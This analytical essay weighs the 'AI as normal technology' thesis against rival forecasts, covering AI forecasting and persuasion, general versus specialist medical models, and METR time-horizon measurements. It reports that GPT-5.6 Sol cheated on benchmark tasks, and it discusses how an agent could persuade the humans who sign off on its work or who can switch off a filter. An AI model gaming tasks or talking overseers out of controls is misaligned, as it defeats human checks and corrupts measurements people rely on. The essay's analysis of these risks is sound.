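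On safety, the AI Futures Project accepts that control is valuable while AI is close to human level. To explain why later systems are different, it borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password is enough against any attacker except Mossad, which nothing on your computer can stop. Intelligence agencies therefore worry about whether their own staff are loyal, which is the human equivalent of alignment.

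Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the guide that this response, which they attribute to the writer Scott Alexander, mostly doesn't engage with their argument, and they declined to answer it point by point. He treats recursive improvement as decisive, but they don't, because they think the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system. They are right that the two sides are arguing from different premises, but their reply leaves the point about laboratories largely unanswered. A company that uses its own model for its own research has no patients to protect and few regulators to satisfy, and the guide doesn't identify the outside bottleneck that would slow it down. A shortage of computing power is an obvious candidate, but they would have to show that it is severe enough.

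### Forecasting geopolitical events

The essay's two most precise forecasts are about what AI can do, although its thesis is mostly about what people do with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI far surpasses people at chess, where speed of calculation matters enormously, but they think few real tasks are like that. They argue that in many tasks, most of the error comes from chance and people already perform close to the best possible level. They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

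The standard way of scoring forecasts makes their reasoning clearer. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability *p* that someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If *q* is the best probability that anyone could give with the available information, a forecaster's average score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

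The first term on the right is the forecaster's own error, which skill can reduce to zero. The second is the irreducible error. For an election in which one candidate has a 70% chance, the irreducible error is 0.21. Someone who says 80% will average 0.22, and a perfect forecaster will average 0.21. If trained people already average 0.22, even a superintelligence could improve on them by only 0.01.

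Alexander objected that experts could have declared such a limit many times before. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying forecasters systematically around 1985 and later identified a small group of "superforecasters" who beat the previous best. The forecasting site Metaculus then found better ways to combine many people's estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never thought of human ability as fixed, since people improve as their tools and data do. Better polls, for example, change *q* itself. That is a fair correction, but it doesn't show that people are near the limit now. To support that claim, they rely on the idea that forecasting is computationally simple, so a trained team with basic software can extract nearly all the information in the data. The only way to test this is to have AI make forecasts and compare the results.

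The Forecasting Research Institute compares language models with people on an ongoing test called ForecastBench. In May 2026, *AI is Not Normal Technology* reported the institute's findings that models had overtaken the median member of the public and trailed superforecasters by about 20%, or roughly a year of progress at recent rates. A straight-line projection had the models matching superforecasters by mid-2027. The critique concluded from this that the normal-technology forecast was already being falsified.

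That goes too far, because the median member of the public is not a trained forecaster, and on these figures the trained ones were still ahead. Reaching parity wouldn't refute the forecast either. Models should catch up with people whether or not people are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy. They should then stop improving if people are close to it, and pass them and keep improving if people are well short of it. The two views therefore predict much the same results up to 2027 and different ones afterwards. ForecastBench's overall score could also favour AI even if people remained better at forecasting elections, because it covers subjects such as share prices as well as geopolitics.

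In September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament open to both people and AI systems. This is stronger evidence in one respect, because serious human forecasters enter and the AI finished ahead of them. But winning a single season also takes luck. If twenty equally skilled contenders entered and four were AI systems, an AI would win one season in five on average. Beating individual entrants is also different from beating a team of trained forecasters who pool their estimates, which was the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor emphasised. If AI systems won season after season, and also beat the combined estimate of the best human entrants on geopolitical questions, there would be strong reason to doubt the forecast. By October 2026 it had not clearly failed, but it looked considerably less likely to hold than it had eighteen months earlier.

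The allowance for "simple automated tools" could complicate such a test. Narayanan and Kapoor say that advances in AI will often improve the human side of the comparison as well. The LessWrong critic replies that if people may use the latest AI, then AI can never be more intelligent than people with AI, almost by definition. The history of chess suggests a way around this. Teams of a person and a computer once beat the strongest computers playing alone, but according to the critic the human partner had become useless by about 2013. A test could likewise compare an AI's forecasts with those of the same AI plus a trained person. If the person added nothing, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would in substance have failed.

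### Persuading people against their own interest

The second prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The LessWrong critic thinks events are already proving this prediction wrong too, but the evidence doesn't quite match its wording.

The critique relies partly on a controlled study from 2025, in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. But changing someone's opinion in a debate is different from getting them to act, and the study doesn't show that GPT-4 would have beaten trained persuaders. The critique also mentions several suicides linked to conversations with chatbots. Those cases involve terrible harm, but they have no human comparison, and it is difficult to know how much the chatbot contributed.

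A closer test would compare AI with people who persuade for a living, and would measure whether listeners act as well as change their minds. For example, an AI and a group of professional fundraisers could each ask strangers for real donations.

Even then, it would be unclear whether donating counts as acting against one's self-interest. It does in a narrow financial sense, and on that reading a clear win for the AI would refute the forecast. But people often give to causes they care about and are glad afterwards, so Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say they meant something more like talking a person out of their savings. Testing that directly would mean harming participants or coming close to it, so there may never be a clean result. Most of the skills used in fundraising would probably carry over to swindling, since both require winning trust and overcoming reluctance, but people resist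 harder when they can see that they stand to lose.

 

The reasons behind the forecast matter more here than its exact wording. Control without alignment depends on people who can refuse an AI's request, such as a manager who must sign a contract before it goes out. An agent could get her signature by convincing her that a bad contract was a good one, without persuading her to ruin herself, so even the skill in ordinary debate that GPT-4 showed in the 2025 study is a concern. Least privilege and automatic monitoring don't have this weakness, because an agent can't persuade a filter to allow a blocked payment, though it could persuade the person who can switch the filter off.

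## Did specialised systems or general models take over?

When Drexler published his report in January 2019, a company that wanted AI to sort its mail or find tumours in scans normally trained a model for that one job. Foundation models offered a cheaper method. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and other people could adapt it to their own task by training it a little further on labelled examples. *Generalist large language models in a specialized world* traces the medical models that followed, from BioBERT to BioGPT and Meditron, and describes a common belief that models trained on one field's data would always beat general ones. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 made even the further training optional for many tasks, because users could show it what they wanted with a few examples in the prompt.

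This method is attractive because most language tasks need much of the same knowledge. A program that summarises leases and one that answers patients' questions both have to understand English, so a developer who trains each from scratch repeats that part of the training.

Matthew Barnett, the participant in the 2023 debate who had proposed an update to Drexler's model, illustrated the saving with invented numbers. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to build a system for any one task from scratch. Alternatively, a developer could spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task. For *n* tasks, the totals in trillions of dollars are

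separate systems: *n*

shared model: 0.999 + 0.001*n*

For one task, a separate system and the shared model each cost $1 trillion. For 100 tasks, separate systems cost $100 trillion in total, while the shared model costs $1.099 trillion, or about $11 billion per task.

Barnett thought that a shared model would also make automation more sudden. If companies needed a separate system for each task, they would automate the most profitable tasks first and the others gradually, as economic growth paid for them. But if they all relied on one general model, they could automate almost nothing until it existed, and then almost any task soon afterwards. He acknowledged that the change might be less sudden, since general ability comes in degrees and GPT-3 already had more of it than GPT-2.

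Most of the example's conclusion follows from its assumption that 99.9% of the cost of each system is common to all of them. If only half were common, so that the general model cost $500 billion and each adaptation another $500 billion, 100 tasks would cost $50.5 trillion. The saving would be less than a factor of two, however many tasks there were. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in high-stakes work, most of the effort goes into making a product safe and reliable, which implies that adaptation is the expensive part.

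Barnett also assumed that a narrow system costs as much to build as a general one. If a narrow system costs *s*, the general model costs *G* and each adaptation costs *a*, the general model is cheaper once

*n* > *G* / (*s* − *a*)

With his numbers, the general model pays for itself as soon as there is a second task. If a narrow system cost only $100 billion, it would take eleven tasks, and if it cost $2 billion, it would take a thousand. Below $1 billion, the general model would never pay for itself. But a hospital or a law firm only has to compare the cost of building its own system with the cost of adapting and renting someone else's, because a model provider has already paid *G* and recovers it from thousands of customers.

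### How the specialists did in tests

A general model could be cheaper than a specialised one and still do worse work. An early comparison came from finance, where the data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT in March 2023, a model with 50 billion parameters trained on a mixture of financial and general text. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month, and when researchers compared the two later that year, GPT-4 did better on most of the financial tests. The comparison was uneven because GPT-4 had probably cost far more to train, but this was for the reason Barnett gave, since OpenAI could spread its costs over every industry and Bloomberg over only one.

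In medicine, also in 2023, Microsoft researchers developed Medprompt, a way of questioning GPT-4. Their program found solved exam questions similar to the new one and put them in the prompt, along with step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4 had written. It then asked the new question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and combined the results. According to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, this matched or beat special medical training on standard tests without changing the model.

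General models do well on exam questions, but GPT-4 was much weaker at some narrower tasks. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) includes a test of finding disease names in medical text. It uses the F1 score, which is lowered by both missed names and false ones. GPT-4 scored 71.3, compared with 90.0 for the best earlier system.

Newer test results are more mixed. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks. On the tasks with checkable answers, general models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic took the first five places, and the best medical model, Baichuan M3, came eighth. On open-ended questions, it came third, behind two versions of GPT-5. Yet medical models generally beat the general models they were built from, and Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, beat some much larger general ones.

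So medical training improves a given model, but a newer and larger general model can be better still. Many comparisons don't separate the effect of medical training from the effect of a model's age and size. *BRIDGE* (2025), a test on text from real clinical practice, attributes part of the medical models' weaker results to the outdated general models they were built on. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but notes that this doesn't show medical training is useless, because the models also differed in age and size.

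Specialised models do best when a job requires one exact answer from a fixed list. In *PsychiatryBench*, Google's medical model MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of Google's much larger general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at sorting cases into specific disorders. But it scored 81.7% at drawing up management plans, while the best general models reached about 96% on open-ended tasks of this sort. A more recent paper, *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), tested models on matching medical terms to entries in a standard vocabulary. General models were less accurate than task-specific ones and often made up answers.

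Specialist models also often do better on medical images. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma, a medical model, outperformed much larger general models at interpreting them, and that its smallest version cost 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialists often did better on the kinds of image they had trained on, but that a general model was a reasonable alternative for rare kinds.

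### The dispute over OpenEvidence

The most heated comparison concerns OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool that, by the company's estimate, about 40% of physicians use. In June 2026 Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published a study in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat both OpenEvidence and a rival specialist tool, UpToDate Expert AI. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the team began with 500 questions from two public tests and used three AI models as judges. Peer reviewers objected that general models had seen the answers to those questions in training, which could bias the judging. The team then added 100 questions based on what physicians had asked, and the general models won again when physicians rated the answers without knowing which tool had produced them.

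OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It alleged that the researchers had a conflict of interest because they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and it had refused. Oermann replied that the researchers stood by their results and had disclosed their interests as required.

Within weeks, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result. In this study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, again without knowing the source. They judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, GPT-5.5 more accurate in about 15%, and the two equal in the rest. OpenEvidence also beat Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and it led on usefulness and quality of sources. However, OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, and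 only 1.2% of the 12,000 it contacted completed the evaluation. Feng, Patel and colleagues have no affiliation with the company, and they did the statistical analysis without knowing which system was which.

The source of the questions may explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues took theirs mainly from OpenEvidence, and they report that the NYU team took its real questions from a hospital version of ChatGPT. Each study therefore favoured the kind of tool its questions came from. Physicians probably ask the two tools different things. One hospital AI director told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general model. When Feng and colleagues used questions from a separate public test, OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, but its margin of wins over losses fell from about 25 percentage points to 14.

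Both studies compare products, so neither shows whether a hospital needs a separately trained model. OpenEvidence's advantage could come from its training on medical literature, from how it searches for sources, or from how it presents them. Feng and colleagues credit engineering and customisation in general, and say that general models might serve the same purpose. They also gave the general models little special prompting, as a busy doctor would, so their study doesn't show the best those models can do.

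### Why some models stay narrow

General models have made much less progress where the necessary knowledge isn't in text. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence, and it learned mainly from structures biologists had determined in the laboratory. DeepMind's weather model GraphCast learned from about four decades of global weather records. Internet text contains little of what either model needs, so in Barnett's terms the shared part of the cost is small.

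Barnett had included driving among the tasks that a general model could take on, and the evidence for this is mixed. Waymo's robotaxis use software designed for driving, which combines data from cameras, radar and laser sensors. But in 2024 Waymo researchers described an experimental driving model built on Gemini. Some general knowledge is clearly useful on the road, such as for recognising an unfamiliar emergency vehicle.

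A general model can use specialised scientific models without replacing them. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed the teams behind 20 agents in real use, three of which paired chemistry models with a general reasoning model. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for hospitals, in which a clinician makes the final decision. These cases come closest to what Drexler expected in 2019, because the narrow models contribute abilities that the general one lacks.

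Running costs are another reason to keep models narrow. Barnett's example counts only the cost of building a system, but larger models generally need more computation every time someone uses them. Even when a general model exists, a company with a repetitive task has an incentive to use a smaller one instead. Barnett expected this too, and thought a translation model could be quite small, whereas an AI chief executive would need to be so general that shrinking it made no sense.

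*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a paper by researchers at the chip company Nvidia, argues that most of a large model's abilities go unused in an agent. The agent's software typically needs the same few kinds of output repeatedly, such as a correctly formatted request to a database. The paper estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. It suggests that companies record the requests their agents make, group similar ones, and train a small model on 10,000 to 100,000 examples from each group. The small model can learn by imitating the large model's answers, a method called distillation.

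Whether a small specialised model is worth setting up depends on how many calls it will handle. Suppose, with invented prices, that a call to a general model costs one cent and a small model does the same work for a twentieth of that. If training, testing and setting up the small model costs $50,000, the company recovers its money after about 5.3 million calls. At a million calls a day, that takes less than a week. At 10,000 calls a day, it takes nearly a year and a half, by which time the provider of the general model may have cut its price or released a better one. The Nvidia researchers also concede that a large shared model can be cheaper than it looks, because requests from many customers keep its hardware busy, while a specialised model's hardware may sit idle. They call this question unsettled.

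A company can also keep both models and use a router, a program that decides which model gets each request. In one version, the small model tries every request and passes the ones it can't handle to the large model. If the small model costs a twentieth as much as the large one and passes on 30% of requests, the average cost is 0.05 + 0.30, or 35% of the cost of using the large model for everything. This saving depends on recognising when the small model has failed, an ability that Narayanan's team found had improved slowly.

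When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that chooses between a fast model and one that reasons for longer. This gives some support to Drexler's 2023 expectation that the best language systems would use several models. But a router like this divides work mainly by difficulty, whereas the chemists and accountants in Drexler's example of a chemical company divide it by speciality.

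The available data on use give the small-model argument only modest support. In a survey that Pan and colleagues ran alongside their interviews, 59% of agents in use relied on more than one model. Some of this was specialisation, with teams sending simple jobs to cheaper models, but other teams kept an old model running because a newer one had broken their software. About 70% used off-the-shelf models without further training, and 17 of the 20 teams interviewed used proprietary ones. These teams said running costs were negligible compared with the salaries of the experts whose time the agents saved. One exception was a team that trained its own model for infrastructure maintenance, where the number of requests made a proprietary model too expensive.

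In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens (fragments of text) processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Among open-weight models, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share in the year to November 2025. OpenRouter's data exclude models that companies run on their own machines, where small models are most likely to be used, so the real decline could be smaller. Still, there is more enthusiasm for small models than evidence that companies are adopting them. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) already recommends them as the default choice for most agents.

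### Specialised models and specialised roles

Drexler responded to the success of general models by arguing that generality makes specialisation easier. This holds up well as a claim about engineering. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a language model with only 0.1 billion parameters, trained on one hospital's data to sort patients' requests. It did better than two far larger models, one general and one medical, though neither had trained on the hospital's data. Similarly, Google made MedGemma from its general model Gemma 3, and it gained medical ability while losing only a little performance on general tests.

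But generality also makes specialised models less necessary and obsolete sooner. A hospital that trains its own version of a model may find a year later that a new general model does the job better, and must then repeat the work or give up. Pan and colleagues found that developers preferred writing instructions to training models further, partly because instructions are more likely to keep working when the model changes. So Drexler was right that specialised models would become easier to make, but it doesn't follow that people will want more of them.

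The reply does not show that his 2019 forecast was right either. He expected broad ability to come from combining narrower systems, but language models had broad ability first and developers specialised them afterwards. General models have taken over most work with language, including translation and programming, so the forecast was wrong there. It was much more accurate for proteins and weather. Small specialised models also have a secure place in repetitive, high-volume work, although most of them are derived from general models and may inherit their flaws.

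Giving general models specialised roles has been far more successful than building specialised models. A company can give a general model instructions, a few documents and access to one database, and sell the result as a legal assistant without changing the model's parameters. Customers mostly buy AI for particular jobs, as Drexler said they would. This is only weak evidence for his account over Bostrom's, because a developer working towards a single superintelligence would presumably also sell its early models for whatever jobs they could do.

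The difference between a model and a role also matters for safety. The hospital's small sorting model can't write a phishing email, whatever instructions it gets. Only its training, its instructions and the limits on its access would stop a general model in the same job from writing one.

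## How long can AI agents now work on their own?

A general model in a narrow role still needs a person to check its work, but an agent that can finish a long job needs checking less often. In 2023 most people used GPT-4 one question at a time. By 2026 companies were handing agents programming jobs that would take a skilled person hours. The best-known measure of this change is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

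METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. METR then runs an AI agent on each task six times, with limits on time and on how much text the agent may process, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

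*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

*P* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. METR also calculates the shorter task length at which *P* is 80%. The fit uses the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten to twenty.

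The horizon counts human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go and need to look up less.

### From four minutes to the end of the scale

Progress by this measure has been very fast. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that the 50% horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

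The pace surprised people at METR too. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works there, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the forecasts she had made a month earlier already seemed much too conservative. The old trend, she wrote, implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year.

The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. METR first estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Aigazine's *AI models now handle 5-hour software tasks autonomously* gives the interval as just under 2 hours to over 20. The new tasks in January raised that estimate by 11% and GPT-5's by 55%, although neither model had changed. In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus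 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, and its interval still ran from 5 hours to 66.

METR can put an upper limit on a model's horizon only if the model fails enough long tasks, and by spring 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models failed. It estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

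OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different problem in June because it cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

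In November METR published new results on a task set that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says some capabilities were still growing exponentially but models remained weaker on tasks that required judgment.

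In an outside check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in the times people took on the tasks, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Including people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could change the doubling time as well.

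Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal steps on the scale are equally hard. METR assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs. On METR's own tasks, difficulty stays close to that line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A model therefore needs to improve much less to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the gain from GPT-4 to o1 fell within this easier range, so it looked more impressive than it was. The later gain, from 40 minutes to 12 hours, fell outside it, so the correction makes progress since 2024 look better by comparison.

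### The price of reliability

An agent that fails half the time may still be useful if a computer can check the results and discard the failures. For other work, a company wants to know how short the tasks must be before it can stop checking them. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on 289-minute tasks and an 80% success rate on 27-minute tasks. The logistic curve through those two points gives the task length for any other success rate.

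The formula above implies that the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*k*. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so

(289/27)^*k* = 4, which gives *k* = ln 4 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.585

A success rate of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, so

(289/*t*)^0.585 = 99, which gives *t* = 289 / 99^(1/0.585) ≈ 0.11 minutes

That is about seven seconds. On the same curve, the agent would manage tasks of about seven minutes with a 90% success rate. Raising the required success rate from 50% to near certainty shortens the tasks the agent can manage by a factor of more than 2,500.

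The seven-second figure extrapolates too far beyond its two data points to count as a measurement. The same calculation on METR's first figures for GPT-5, 137 minutes and 25 minutes, gives 29 seconds, which would make GPT-5 more dependable than the newer, stronger model. The curve also passes through the range where Fithian found that the straight-line assumption fails. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and would be distorted by a few broken ones. If 2% of the tasks had faulty marking, even a perfect agent could not score 99%.

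The comparison with GPT-5 does suggest that the 50% and 80% horizons may grow at different times, even if their trends are similar over several years. Between August and November 2025, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose from 25 minutes to 27. METR expects the two to grow at similar rates in the long run, and later results support this, since the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was about 4 hours.

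METR's data contain both patterns that Narayanan distinguished, consistent failure on some tasks and occasional failure on others. On tasks of roughly 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning failed attempts would help with the mixed third, but a company would still have about a third of its tasks unfinished.

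The Princeton reliability study, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with Stephan Rabanser in February 2026, found that reliability was improving far more slowly than accuracy. A company that leaves an agent alone for a day also depends on the agent recognising its own failures, which the study measured but METR's time horizon does not directly show.

### Work that nobody tidied up first

METR chooses tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can mark, which real jobs seldom have. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that the human completion times came from a small, unrepresentative group of people, and that the tasks rarely have penalties for mistakes, rarely require economising on a limited resource, and never involve working with or against other agents. METR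 had itself listed these differences between its tasks and real work. It had also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as a day and a half of an employee's work. But "almost nothing" is too strong, because the trend doesn't seem to be limited to METR's tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth. Horizon lengths differed greatly between benchmarks, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

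In April 2026, the Princeton group and many co-authors proposed another kind of test, which they call open-world evaluation. Their project, CRUX, evaluates AI on long, messy tasks. These tests can reveal failures that automatic marking would miss, but each one takes too much human attention for anyone to run hundreds and fit a curve, so the results are closer to case studies.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took this approach, giving agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both case studies. METR's November tasks had similar results. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical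 arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the shortfall on open-ended work did not surprise him. The newest models also fall short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to giving a time horizon for everyday work. It estimates how often agents completed OpenAI researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight hours.

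These percentages allow a rough version of METR's calculation. A logistic curve fitted to each month's results, using the logarithmic midpoints of the two bands, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to the pace on METR's tests. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These figures are imprecise, because each curve rests on only two bands and both 80% points lie outside them. But the pattern resembles what the Princeton group found. Agents now succeed on much longer jobs, while the length of the jobs they complete dependably has grown slowly.

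The technology writer Naam makes a similar argument from more detailed OpenAI data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He also puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes, but the exact match is partly luck, because he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. He gets 9 minutes for Google. Extrapolating METR's results to the same models gives horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

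Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knows the code may need only a tenth as long, which would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Another part may come from the choice of tasks. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. If they moved on to harder jobs of the same length, the success rate would understate the improvement. Naam is right that the benchmark horizon does not describe ordinary work, but the slow growth he finds at 80% is less certain than the gap itself.

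### How long people let agents run

People's use of agents reflects how far they trust them, which is a separate matter from what the agents can do. At OpenAI, the time agents worked per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour working days each day, according to a Russian-language account of the company's data, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen.

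This is a large increase in delegation, but it doesn't show how long any one agent went unsupervised. Split evenly, 5.7 working days (about 46 hours) would be more than eleven hours each for four agents, or under three hours each for sixteen. People may also step in during a long run. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

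OpenAI's researchers are also very unusual users. They understand the models, and they work on software, where agents do best. In a broader 2025 survey of working agents by Pan and colleagues, 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to step in. The figure has probably changed since, but it suggests that most companies then gave agents much less autonomy than the benchmarks would have allowed. The normal-technology thesis predicts this kind of delay from slow-moving organisations, but unreliable agents would also explain it, and these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

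### Is a sixteen-hour job still a service?

Every task on METR's list is a bounded service by Drexler's definition, because it has a fixed goal, a limit on time and computing, and an end. A job that takes a person sixteen hours differs from translating a lease only in size, so longer time horizons are not evidence against the services model. Even a one-year horizon would fit the model if the agent stopped after delivering the result.

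An agent with memory and an open-ended aim may not need a long horizon. The agent that runs the contract office from month to month mostly does small jobs, such as reading a letter or chasing a signature. METR similarly explains that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are not a thousand-hour task. But the agent does need to be reliable. If it did 20 jobs a day and got 99% of them right, it would still make a mistake about once every five days, and one of those mistakes might be missing a deadline that nobody else was tracking.

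Long bounded jobs weaken one of the protections Drexler had in mind. In a longer job, the agent has to choose more intermediate goals for itself, and a person sees less of how it reached the result. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tasks with a fixed goal and a fixed budget, so those limits alone do not ensure that an agent does the work as intended, let alone that it stays within its permissions.

It is hard to say how common standing agents are. Usage figures record steps, hours and numbers of agents. To count standing agents, we would also need to know whether each agent keeps its memory between jobs, who sets its next goal and what makes it stop. Some cases are also hard to classify. Monitoring training runs is one of the jobs OpenAI's agents do best, with a success rate of 79%. It looks like a standing duty because the agent has to keep watching for trouble, but the job ends when the run does.

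The limited evidence suggests that most agents at work in 2025 were closer to services, since people stepped in after a few actions. That fits Drexler's claim that customers have little practical reason to want anything else. But customers who can't trust an agent to run overnight will keep it on short jobs even if they would prefer longer ones. A better test will come if agents become much more reliable. If companies still buy single results then, they evidently wanted services. If they instead let agents work longer on their own, they had accepted the limits only because agents were unreliable.

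### How AI 2027 has kept pace

*AI 2027*, the rival forecast to the normal-technology thesis, included a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Readers began checking it within months. In August 2025, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread, that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Another commenter pointed out that the curve reached 4 hours by the end of the year, and could not see any 2025 model managing eight or more times GPT-5's horizon. A third noted that the scenario required a score of 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench by the end of August. The best score had risen from about 64% when the scenario came out to 75%, about half the required increase.

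The second commenter was right about 2025, since Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes, but Claude Mythos Preview reached the 4-hour threshold in early 2026. The scenario had allowed about nine months from its publication and it took about twelve, so progress ran at about three quarters of the forecast speed. The forecast had looked refuted in August but turned out to be only a few months late, though a single threshold is weak evidence about pace.

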